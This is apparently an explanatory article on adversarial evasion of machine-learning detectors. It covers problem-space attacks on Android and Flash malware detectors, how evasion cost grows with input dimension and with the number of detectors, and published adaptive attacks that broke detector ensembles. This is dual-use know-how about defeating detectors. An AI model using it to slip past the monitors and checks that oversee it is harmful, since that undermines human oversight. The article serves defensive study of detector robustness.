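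### From feature vectors to working files

Many attacks never produce a real file. The attacker's search ends with a feature vector, a list of numbers such as the keyword counts a malicious PDF should have, and somebody still has to build a PDF with those counts. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of such vectors the feature space and the set of actual images, programs and documents the problem space. For images the two are nearly the same, since the pixel values are the picture. But many programs can share one feature vector, some vectors match no working program, and there is usually no formula for turning a vector back into code.

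Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for an attack in the problem space:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the changes, for example by adding code without removing any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The object must still do what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice a set of tests has to stand in for one.
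- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it, which often takes human judges to establish.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever happens to the object before the detector scores it, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Preprocessing can defeat an attack that meets the other requirements. One earlier attack on Android malware detectors added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions. The app behaved as before, but a defender could find the unused permissions and remove them.

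Real changes also bring other changes with them. Suppose an attacker wants to add a function call that should lower the detector's score by 3. The call needs valid arguments and supporting code, which might raise the score by 1 or lower it further. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features, and an attacker generally cannot predict their effect.

Provably, a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. The converse also requires that the attacker can turn every permitted feature change into a real change to the object. If that is possible for only some features, the attacker can confine the search to those. The number of independent directions left is the editable dimension, r, and a smaller r generally makes evasion harder.

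Pierazzi and colleagues tested how much protection such constraints give by attacking DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, and a hardened version of it called Sec-SVM. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack copied pieces of code from legitimate apps into malicious ones and ensured that the added code never ran. Each piece could add at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous. With full knowledge of the detector, the attack evaded both versions with every modified app it managed to build. Changing an app's code took less than 100 seconds in most cases.

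The 100% figure excludes apps on which the code-analysis software crashed. There is also less evidence of plausibility than of evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that code taken from real apps is realistic by construction. They checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, but report no trial with human analysts.

The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, but the finished apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the ordinary detector. Counting changed features therefore overstated how much extra work the hardening caused.

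### When the attacker can only add

*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), by Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, examines a restriction common to many kinds of malware. Flash was a format for web animations and games, and removing a single frame or script from a Flash file can break it, so the attacker could only add material. The detector counted 50 kinds of element and function call, capping each count at 10, and the attacker could raise any of these counts up to the cap.

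At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 additions were enough to evade every support vector machine tested, whether its boundary was flat or curved. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, still detected 40% of the attacks. It has no gradient to follow, so the attackers used a support vector machine as a surrogate. Maiorca and colleagues warn that the surrogate may have been a poor match, and that a direct attack might do better.

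Maiorca and colleagues did not run an unrestricted attack for comparison, so their study does not measure how much the restriction hindered the attacker. They explain that the restriction failed to protect the detector because none of the 50 features was much more common in malware than in legitimate files. Malware therefore had no telltale feature that the attacker was unable to remove, and adding enough ordinary material made the malicious files look legitimate.

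Retraining the detectors on attack samples helped only a little. Maiorca and colleagues estimated the overlap between malicious and legitimate files in the feature space, which gives an upper bound on the error of the best possible classifier. This bound rose by 0.076 after 100 additions. It rose by 0.131 when the attack targeted a retrained detector, because the attacker had to imitate legitimate files more closely. The estimate assumes that both groups follow simple bell-shaped distributions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Maiorca and colleagues ran the attacks on feature counts and built only some working files, by hand.

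### Why text is the hard case

Pixel values come in small steps, so an attacker can treat them as continuous and round at the end. This doesn't work for text, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "free" to "complimentary", and a gradient can point towards values that correspond to no text. Liu, Sun and colleagues explain in *MultiEvasion* that detectors that read the raw bytes of a program pose the same problem. The first layer of such a detector replaces each byte with a short list of numbers, and the attacker cannot apply a gradient on those numbers directly to the byte. For discrete inputs in general, Biggio and colleagues suggest looking at the permitted neighbours of the current input and choosing the one that lies most nearly in the direction the gradient indicates.

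Liu and colleagues can identify bytes that are safe to change, such as padding at the end of a program file, which Windows never loads. They could also run an altered program to confirm that it still worked. Text has no equivalent of the padding or the test. Changing one letter turns "Your payment is now due" into "Your payment is not due" and reverses the meaning. "Send us the money today" shares no word with the original but makes much the same demand. A count of changed letters or words would wrongly treat the first rewrite as the smaller change.

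A change to text can also preserve its meaning without looking plausible. Gilmer and colleagues mention spammers who deliberately misspelled the words that filters looked for. Readers still understood the advertisement, though it was clearly not careful writing. This matters only if the attacker has to deceive the reader as well as the filter.

For text attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues list two checks on plausibility. One is a limit on the edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, and the other is a study in which people judge the results. An edit limit is easy to apply but excludes most natural rewrites. People can accept those rewrites, but studies are slow, and the measured success of an attack then depends partly on who the judges are and what they have to decide.

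Text is hard to search, but even a short message can have many acceptable variants. If each word in a 20-word message had three acceptable forms and the choices were independent, the message would have 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. In real sentences the choices affect one another and many combinations read badly, so the true number is lower, but there is no agreed way to count it.

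## How the cost of evasion depends on the number of inputs and detectors

For a linear detector, the effect of the input dimension is a matter of arithmetic. Let the detector's weights be w₁ to w_d, and suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by at most e. The score falls furthest if they lower every coordinate that has a positive weight by e and raise every coordinate that has a negative weight by e. Each coordinate then contributes e times the absolute value of its weight, so the total fall is

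$$
e\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_d|).
$$

With the toy detector's weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and e = 4, this gives 4 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 14, the same fall that the perturbation (−4, 4, −4) produced.

Goodfellow and colleagues rely on this sum when they argue that many small changes add up. How fast it grows with d depends on the weights. Comparing detectors also requires a common scale, because multiplying a detector's weights and threshold by ten leaves its verdicts unchanged. Suppose the weights have a Euclidean length of 1 and equal sizes, so that each is 1/√d or −1/√d. Their absolute values then add up to √d, so the score can fall by e√d. With e = 8/255 (eight brightness levels out of 255), this is about 1.7 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (d = 3,072) and about 12.2 for one of 224 by 224 (d = 150,528).

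Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If a single coordinate had all the weight, the score could fall by only 8/255, no matter how many other coordinates there were.

Random noise has much less effect. If each coordinate moves up or down by e at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by e times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is about 0.03 at either resolution. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can therefore change the score about 55 times as much as random noise typically does on the small image, and 388 times as much on the large one. A classifier can tolerate noise and still be easy to attack, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

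### From a weighted sum to a neural network

Over a short distance, a neural network's output is close to a weighted sum of its inputs, with the gradient as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this holds over useful distances because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In their fast gradient sign method, which relies on this near-linearity, the attacker computes the gradient once and changes every coordinate by e in the direction of the gradient's sign. With e = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this step raised the error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of digits. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

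In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' expectation that the effect would grow in proportion to d. That expectation assumes that the average weight stays the same size as inputs are added. Before training, however, engineers usually set a network's weights at random and make them smaller where a unit has more inputs, so that signals neither grow nor shrink from one layer to the next. A typical weight on d inputs is then about 1/√d, and d changes of that size add up to √d.

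Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for deep networks at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture. Many paths lead from a pixel to the output, but the random weights shrink each path's contribution just enough to offset the number of paths, so the result does not depend on how the network is laid out. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks but not networks with residual connections, which carry a signal past some layers.

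Training changes the weights and breaks the theorem's assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. The summed absolute gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Training on attacked images weakened the trend, and enough of this training eliminated it, at about the point where accuracy on ordinary images began to fall.

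### Whether the signal grows as well

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension. The attacker's effect on the score may grow with the number of coordinates, but a genuine image's score is also a sum over coordinates. If the new pixels carry evidence as strong as the old ones, both sums grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same.

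To check this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting them to misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The input dimension had grown 51-fold, so if the signal had stayed the same size, the attacker should have needed only a seventh as much change per pixel.

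They also constructed two classes of image on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker who follows its gradient to the boundary therefore turns the right half grey, at which point a person would also be unsure which class the image belongs to.

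The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives two conditions that help explain this case, assuming that both the classifier and the correct rule are linear. An adversarial example exists if the input lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, since a change can then cross the first without reaching the second. One also exists if the two boundaries lie at a large angle to each other. In the black-and-white example the boundaries coincide, so neither condition holds.

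Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on that angle. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction of low variation without misclassifying any training image, and the tilt brings it close to all of them. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the tilt depended on regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. Strong regularisation kept the boundary nearly perpendicular to the line joining the average images of the two classes, while weak regularisation let it tilt and produced strong adversarial examples.

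Differences in training may explain why their enlarged digits and the enlarged photographs of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues seem to give opposite results. An enlarged image holds no new information, so a classifier could average neighbouring pixels and be no worse off than with the original. The ordinarily trained networks did not learn to do this, but the networks with strong protection behaved as if they had. Higher resolution creates more ways for a detector's boundary to be badly placed, but whether it is badly placed depends on how the detector was trained.

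Experiments that enlarge small images may not show what happens with real detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore started with large images and shrank them. They used pictures of seeds and dishes and AI-generated images, at four sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 models, each at a single size. For the most robust model at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. This change fell by a factor of about 6 for the dishes and 23 for the generated images between the smallest and largest size.

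Measured by the typical change to a pixel, those factors are about 2.4 and 4.8. These models therefore became easier to attack at higher resolution, but by less than the factor of 6.25 that the √d rule predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is the cause.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a less regular pattern from an earlier experiment. Robustness generally fell as inputs grew, but the smallest inputs were also less robust under all but one of the attacks. The evidence suggests that robustness tends to fall as input dimension grows, but that dimension alone does not determine this and a defender can weaken the effect.

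### What several constraints cost together

An ensemble requires one perturbation to do several jobs. Near the original input, a linear approximation can stand in for each detector's score. Let b_j be the amount by which score j has to fall, and let a_j be the direction of steepest fall, which is the gradient with its sign reversed. The target output adds a constraint of the same kind, in which the logit of the wanted label has to overtake its strongest rival. From here on, k counts all the constraints, so nine detectors and a target output make k = 10. The attacker wants the shortest δ that satisfies

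$$
a_j\cdot\delta \ge b_j \quad \text{for } j=1,\dots,k.
$$

If the shortest solution meets every requirement exactly, its squared length is bᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b, where the rows of the matrix A are the directions a_j. The entries of AAᵀ depend only on the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, so the input dimension affects the solution's length only through these quantities.

An idealised symmetrical case shows how the angles affect the cost. Every requirement is b, every gradient has length ℓ, and every pair of directions has the same cosine c, which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With one constraint, the attacker moves straight along a₁ and the cost is b/ℓ.

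With k constraints, let s be the sum of all the a_j. Its squared length is the sum of k terms equal to ℓ² and k(k−1) terms equal to cℓ², which makes kℓ²(1 + (k−1)c). Adding up the constraints shows that s·δ must be at least kb. Since s·δ cannot exceed the length of s times the length of δ,

$$
\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{kb}{\|s\|} \;=\; \frac{b}{\ell}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.
$$

A change in the direction of s makes equal progress on every constraint and achieves this bound, so the square root is the exact ratio of the smallest change that satisfies every constraint to the smallest change that satisfies one.

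| Number of constraints | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

Meeting ten unrelated constraints takes a perturbation about three times as large as meeting one. If each pair of constraint directions has a cosine of 0.5, meeting ten takes a perturbation only 35% larger, and adding another ninety makes little difference. For any positive pairwise cosine c, the perturbation never needs to be more than 1/√c times as large as for one constraint, because the attacker can move the input along the component that all the directions share.

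Conflict between constraints has a much larger effect. Suppose there are two constraints, with directions (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.436), each requiring progress of 1. Their cosine is −0.9. To satisfy the first, the attacker moves one unit to the right, which sets the second back by 0.9. They must then move up by 4.36 to satisfy the second, for a total change of length 4.5. Two conflicting constraints can therefore require a larger change than ten unrelated ones. If the two directions were exactly opposite, no change would satisfy both linear constraints.

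However, an operator cannot make many detectors all conflict strongly with one another. The squared length of s is never negative, so c cannot fall below −1/(k−1). This limit is −1 for two constraints and about −0.11 for ten.

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reached an equivalent result for a network that performs M tasks on the same image, such as labelling objects and estimating depth, and an attacker who wants to disrupt all of them. They measured vulnerability by the length of the average gradient, which is shorter when the tasks' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation c, their expression reduces to √((1 + (M−1)c)/M), which is the reciprocal of the cost above. In their experiments, attacks became harder as the number of tasks grew.

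### Which angles to expect

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions averages zero and typically deviates from it by only 1/√d, which is 0.018 for the small colour image and 0.003 for the large one. A cosine like −0.9 therefore almost never arises by chance. When c is near 0, each new constraint adds to the cost of evasion, but meeting it doesn't undo the progress made on the others.

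Detectors are usually related, because their makers train them to catch similar attacks and pass similar legitimate inputs. A defender can measure the angles between their gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) computed the cosine between the gradients of pairs of models and found that pairs with a higher cosine were fooled by more similar perturbations. The measurement is quick because it doesn't require running any attacks. It is only a relative measure, because the outcome also depends on the size of the gradients, which is ℓ in the formula above. At any given angle, a detector with a steeper score takes a smaller perturbation to evade.

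The target output may conflict with a detector more than another detector would. If a detector's score rises in nearly the same direction as the logit of the wanted label, each step towards that label also moves the input closer to being flagged. Requiring a particular label does not necessarily make an attack much harder by itself. In the image tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, which involved no separate detector, aiming for a chosen label was only modestly harder than aiming for any wrong one.

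If k constraints have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, and the typical change per coordinate is fixed, the progress an attacker can make on each constraint is proportional to √(d/k), where d is the number of coordinates. With ten such constraints, gradients of length 1 and a typical change of 8/255 per coordinate, an attacker can move a single score on the large image by 12.2, or all ten by 3.8 each. On the small image, the attacker can move a single score by 1.7, or all ten by 0.55 each. The large image has 49 times as many coordinates, so a defender would need 490 unrelated constraints on it to limit the attacker to the progress that ten allow on the small image. This comparison assumes that the scores a detector has to separate stay equally far apart as resolution rises, which Tanay and Griffin dispute.

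### Fewer directions to edit

Few attackers can change every coordinate freely. If they can move only in r independent directions, they cannot use the part of the gradient that lies outside those directions. A random set of r directions captures on average a fraction r/d of the gradient's squared length. The usable gradient is then √(r/d) times as long as the full one, so the attacker needs a Euclidean change √(d/r) times as large. With d = 3,072 and r = 30, the change must be about ten times as large.

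*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves this relation for linear classifiers. It also points out that a tenfold increase in the required perturbation may not protect an image. If the original perturbation was far too small for people to see, an attacker confined to 1% of the directions may still produce a change that nobody notices.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the relation on neural networks in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They attacked classifiers for digits, small photographs and the 224 by 224 images of ImageNet, restricting each attack to a random set of pixel values or a random set of perpendicular directions. For each number of directions r, they plotted the attack success rate against the perturbation budget. After they multiplied the budgets by √(r/d), the curves for different values of r almost coincided. The attacks became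 much less successful only when r fell below about 10% of d.

That rescaling applies to a Euclidean budget, which the attacker can concentrate on the remaining coordinates. The attacker can't do this when the limit applies to each coordinate separately. Losing 99% of the coordinates then removes about 99% of the terms in the sum, so each remaining coordinate has to move about a hundred times as far. Godfrey and colleagues found that the success curves for such limits coincided when the rescaling factor was r/d. On the small colour image with r = 30, an attack that had needed a change of 8/255 on every coordinate would need 3.2 on each of the thirty, which is impossible because brightness only ranges from 0 to 1.

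Real attackers do not choose their directions at random, as Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge. If thirty coordinates carried half of the squared length of the gradient, an attacker who could edit only those would need a change just 1.4 times as long, in Euclidean distance, as one who could edit every coordinate. A defender who bases the score on features that attackers cannot change gains more than the formula suggests. The number of editable directions is therefore a rough guide to the difficulty of evasion, which ultimately depends on how strongly the detector relies on those directions.

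### When no direction satisfies everything

When there are many constraints and few editable directions, there may be no change that makes progress on every constraint at once. If the gradients point in random directions, J. G. Wendel's 1962 theorem gives the exact probability that such a change exists.

The simplest interesting case has two editable directions and three constraints. For each constraint, a line through the starting point separates the changes that help from those that hurt. The three lines cut the plane into six sectors, and all changes within a sector help the same constraints and hurt the rest. Three constraints allow eight patterns of helping and hurting, but the six sectors produce only six of them. If each gradient is equally likely to point either way, the attacker can make progress on all three constraints at once with probability 6/8.

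Wendel's formula extends this count to any k and r:

$$
P = \frac{1}{2^{\,k-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{k-1}{i}.
$$

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) notes that this probability equals the chance of getting at most r − 1 heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When k is no larger than r, k − 1 tosses cannot produce more than r − 1 heads, so a suitable direction always exists. When k = 2r, there are 2r − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the chance is exactly one half. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) states the same threshold in geometric terms.

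For r = 30, the probability is about 99% with 45 constraints, 50% with 60, 4% with 75 and less than 0.1% with 90. The drop becomes steeper as r grows. An attacker who can edit all 3,072 values of a small colour image would have an even chance of satisfying 6,144 random constraints, far more than any practical ensemble has. Wendel's limit therefore matters mainly when the attacker has few directions to move in because the input must stay plausible.

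The result requires only weak assumptions about the random gradients. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves it by reversing vectors and counting how many of the 2ᵏ sign combinations leave a common direction of progress. That number doesn't depend on the angles between the vectors, provided that every r of them are linearly independent. This condition fails if, for example, two vectors lie on the same line. According to *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023), such failures can be common when the vectors take only discrete values, but for a broad class of distributions they change the probability by an exponentially small amount.

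Real ensembles are most likely to violate the assumption that each gradient is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite direction. Detectors trained for the same purpose tend to agree, and when they do, a common direction can exist even if k is far above 2r. If detectors are deliberately opposed, far fewer than 2r could rule out a common direction.

If attackers can only add to the input, as with the PDF and Flash detectors, the number of constraints they can satisfy roughly halves. Requiring that none of the r coordinates decrease adds r constraints to the original k. If the gradients are random and symmetrical in every coordinate, Wendel's formula applies to k + r constraints in r dimensions, and the chance of satisfying them all falls to one half at k = r instead of k = 2r.

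Even if the scores were linear, an attacker following a direction that makes progress on every requirement might have to go very far to meet them all. For random gradients and r available directions, the smallest change that meets k equal requirements exactly is about √(k/(1 − k/r)) times as large as the change needed for one. With r = 30, this factor is about 3.9 for ten requirements and 7.7 for twenty, compared with 3.2 and 4.5 if r were much larger than k. The attacker can exceed some requirements, so the change needed can be somewhat smaller. On the small colour image, having only thirty directions already makes the change ten times as large, so meeting ten requirements would take a change roughly forty times as large as meeting one with every coordinate free.

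### What the extra detectors cost the defender

An ensemble that rejects an input if any member flags it also rejects every legitimate input that any member flags by mistake. Ten independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would together flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of legitimate inputs. A mail provider with ten million legitimate messages a day would hold back about 956,000 of them, compared with 100,000 for one detector.

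To bring the joint false-alarm rate down to 1%, the operator has to raise every threshold until each detector's rate is about 0.1%, which makes each detector easier to evade. Suppose the scores of legitimate inputs follow a bell curve. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and one with a 0.1% rate is 3.09 above it. If an unmodified attack scores 5 standard deviations above the average on every detector, its score has to fall by 2.67 to pass the single detector, but by only 1.91 to pass each of the ten.

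If the ten directions are unrelated, the total change needed to evade all ten detectors is 1.91 × 3.16, or 6.0, which is 2.3 times the change needed to evade the single detector. The looser thresholds reduce the advantage of using ten detectors from 3.16 to 2.3. With a hundred such detectors, they reduce it from 10 to 4.8.

Similar detectors raise some of their false alarms on the same inputs, so the operator doesn't have to loosen their thresholds as much, but they also give less protection before any loosening. If the cosine between directions and the correlation between scores are both 0.5, a joint false-alarm rate of 1% puts the ten thresholds at about 3.03. The attacker's total cost is then 1.97 × 1.35, or 2.66, almost the same as for one detector, so the nine extra detectors would give the operator no added protection against this attack.

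The result depends on the attack's score before modification. If that score is 10, it has to fall a long way whichever threshold applies, so loosening the threshold matters less and ten similar detectors raise the cost of evasion by about 23%. The calculation also leaves out attackers who do not adapt. A varied ensemble may catch many more of them, because an unmodified attack that one detector misses may score highly on another.

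### Where the linear calculation fails

All these estimates use gradients taken at the original input, so they assume that the network is approximately linear around it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found strong support for this assumption when the changes are small. In networks trained in several ways, the average size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how often an attack would succeed when it could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of the brightness range. Godfrey and colleagues found that a linear formula fits their curves, and they take this as evidence that networks behave linearly over the relevant distances.

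*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the study computed exactly where the pieces meet along a line from an image. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the direction of the fast gradient sign attack crossed significantly more boundaries than a random direction did. The network could still be nearly linear along the attack direction if its slope changes little at most of the boundaries. Counting the boundaries does not measure how much the slope changes.

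The linear approximation is least reliable when it predicts that the attacker must move far from the original. When the two gradients conflict with a cosine of −0.9, the attacker must move 4.5 times as far. Both gradients may change direction over that distance, which could remove the conflict or make it worse. A detector's output may also flatten out, as it did for some of the PDF detectors, or a pixel may reach its maximum value. The true distance may therefore be larger or smaller than the linear estimate.

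The formulas do not apply to detectors without a gradient, such as random forests. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, were much less vulnerable than ordinary networks. They suspected a trade-off, because the near-linear behaviour that exposes ordinary networks to attack also makes them easy to train.

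## What tests of combined detectors have found

How much harder an ensemble makes evasion depends on angles and distances that vary from one set of detectors to the next, so researchers have to measure it. They began with single detectors. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined the ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose ways of detecting adversarial examples. Three were neural networks trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. Three used principal component analysis, which describes an image by the directions in which a collection of images varies most. Two applied other statistical tests, one blurred the image, and one randomised the network.

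Each detector was tested against up to three attackers: one who did not know the detector was there, one who had full knowledge of it, and one who had a surrogate trained on separate data.

Even against an attacker unaware of them, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their developers had believed, partly because the developers had tested them on weak attacks. The detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger standard attack on colour photographs, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of legitimate images. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

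Some apparent successes came from quirks of the handwritten digits in MNIST. The pixels at the edge of these images are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks made some of them slightly positive. A detector based on principal components detected this difference, which an attacker could avoid by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same method found no difference between attacked and clean images.

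Attackers who had only a surrogate model did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. Attacks built against one copy of Metzen's detector got past another copy, trained on different data, 84% of the time. Allowing a 28% larger perturbation raised this to 98%.

The detector by Feinman and colleagues, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, held up best. On colour photographs, an attacker needed a perturbation about five times as large to evade it, although people still could not see the change. The detector is effectively an ensemble, because the attacker cannot know which parts will be off and has to find one perturbation that works on nearly all the random versions. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

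Another of the ten was an ensemble by design. Xin Li and Fuxin Li placed a linear classifier on each of several inner layers of the network and rejected an image if any of them objected. On digits, the first classifier caught 62% of attacks and flagged 37% of legitimate images. The whole cascade flagged 92% of legitimate digits and 98% of legitimate photographs, so it was useless before anyone tried to evade it. (Five independent stages with a false-alarm rate of 37% would together flag 90%.)

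### Three unrelated detectors joined together

Warren He and colleagues, including Carlini, then asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They combined three detectors from the earlier study that had not been designed to work together: Gong's, Metzen's, and the one by Feinman and colleagues that compares an image with training images. The combined detector rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

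The attackers had full knowledge of all three detectors and treated "flagged" as an extra label. On CIFAR-10, using the detectors together raised the mean L2 perturbation by about 60%, from 0.11 without them to 0.18, and the changes remained invisible. In the symmetrical linear case, a target label and three detectors with unrelated gradients would double the perturbation, which is somewhat more than the measured increase. The comparison is rough because the original photograph normally passes these detectors already, so the attacker only has to avoid setting them off.

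He and colleagues conclude that evading the ensemble required hardly more perturbation than evading its strongest member. But they don't report perturbation sizes for the individual members in the same set-up. The earlier study found that Metzen's detector alone raised the required perturbation by 34%, on a network with a different starting point. If that percentage carries over, adding the other two detectors raised the required perturbation by about a fifth.

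To explain the result, they made attacks against each detector separately and checked how often the same images got past the others.

| Attack made against | Gets past Gong | Gets past Metzen | Gets past Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Their explanation is that attacks transfer: an image that fools one detector often fools another, so the attacker has less work to do. The 96% and 92% are weak evidence for this, because Feinman's detector did not work on colour photographs even against attackers who made no attempt to evade it.

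The detector in the bottom row is so weak that evading it is much like attacking an undefended classifier, so 21% and 18% roughly estimate how often an ordinary attack gets past Gong's and Metzen's detectors by chance. (In the earlier study, 19% of ordinary attacks got past Metzen's.) Images made to evade one of these two detectors got past the other at more than twice these rates, so the two do share weaknesses. But about half of the images made against one failed against the other, and the attacker needed a joint search to evade both.

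The ensemble would also have been hard to use. On colour photographs, Carlini and Wagner found that Gong's detector had to flag 40% of legitimate images to catch 70% of attacks. Metzen's detector had a false-alarm rate of 28%. If the two detectors' false alarms were independent, at least one of them would flag 57% of legitimate images.

These experiments were small. He and colleagues drew 100 test images from each collection and discarded those that the classifier already got wrong. The largest images were 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers expected larger images to be easier to attack but did not test any.

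### Ensembles designed to cover each other's gaps

The same study covers two defences whose designers chose parts that would complement each other. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels, and on a copy smoothed with a median filter. It flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. Reducing the colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues had reported that the defence separated attacked from clean images with 99.74% accuracy against two attacks that did not take it into account.

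The other defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, uses one generalist classifier for all ten digits and twenty specialists trained on subsets of the digits. It treats an image as suspect if the relevant classifiers do not confidently assign it the same label. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the specialists at once.

He and colleagues attacked both with full knowledge and succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean L2 perturbations. The specialist row is not comparable with the others, because the attacker there had to produce a chosen label with very high confidence.

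| Ensemble | Images | One undefended classifier | Strongest part alone | Whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 3.65 | not reported | 3.87 |

The specialists increased the perturbation needed by only 6%, and part of that increase may come from the attackers' slightly stricter confidence requirement for the ensemble. Abbasi and Gagné had built the specialists around the mistakes that attacks most often cause, such as misreading a digit as one that resembles it. Yet they were weakest against attacks aimed at these mistakes, which needed a mean perturbation of only 3.06.

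On digits, fooling the whole feature-squeezing defence took a perturbation 23% larger than fooling its strongest part, the reduction in colour levels. This perturbation was more than three times as large as the one needed to fool the undefended classifier, though He et al. call it very small. It also exceeds 3.81, the size at which, according to Carlini and Wagner, people begin to notice changes to a digit, so an attacker who needed an invisible change would have had some difficulty with this ensemble.

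On CIFAR-10, the changes that evaded the whole ensemble averaged about 0.601, while the search against colour reduction alone returned 0.945. An image that evades the ensemble must be misclassified, and its copy with fewer colours must produce nearly the same answer, so such an image will almost always evade colour reduction on its own. Changes averaging about 0.601 must therefore have been enough to evade colour reduction too, but the search missed them.

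Rounding colours left the attackers without a gradient to follow through that part of the defence. When they attacked the whole ensemble, they followed the gradients of the other two branches, which evidently led to better solutions. The same problem may have affected the results on digits. Either 3.86 or 4.76 could be too high, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than 23%.

Later work has not settled whether ensembles help. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports that an ensemble based on image transformations was less robust to adaptive attacks than expected. *CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, found that the earlier literature was divided and called the question unresolved.

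### A high score that a better search removed

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, describes an ensemble made from the layers of a single image classifier. The defence stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and several layers of the network each score every label. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores and takes each label's third-highest score across the layers. High scores from only one or two layers are therefore not enough for a label to be chosen, so an attacker has to mislead several layers together.

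The defence reportedly had a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10. The figure seemed credible partly because making large changes to a blank image until the network classified it as a cat produced cat-like features, which is typical of networks that really are robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defence independently in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with the published code and ran AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that the defence's makers had used. Robust accuracy was 61.8% at a budget of 8/255. They could not check the 72% figure because the larger models behind the original paper's higher figures were not public. Adaptive attacks then reduced robust accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred labels, it fell from 47.9% to 13.6%.

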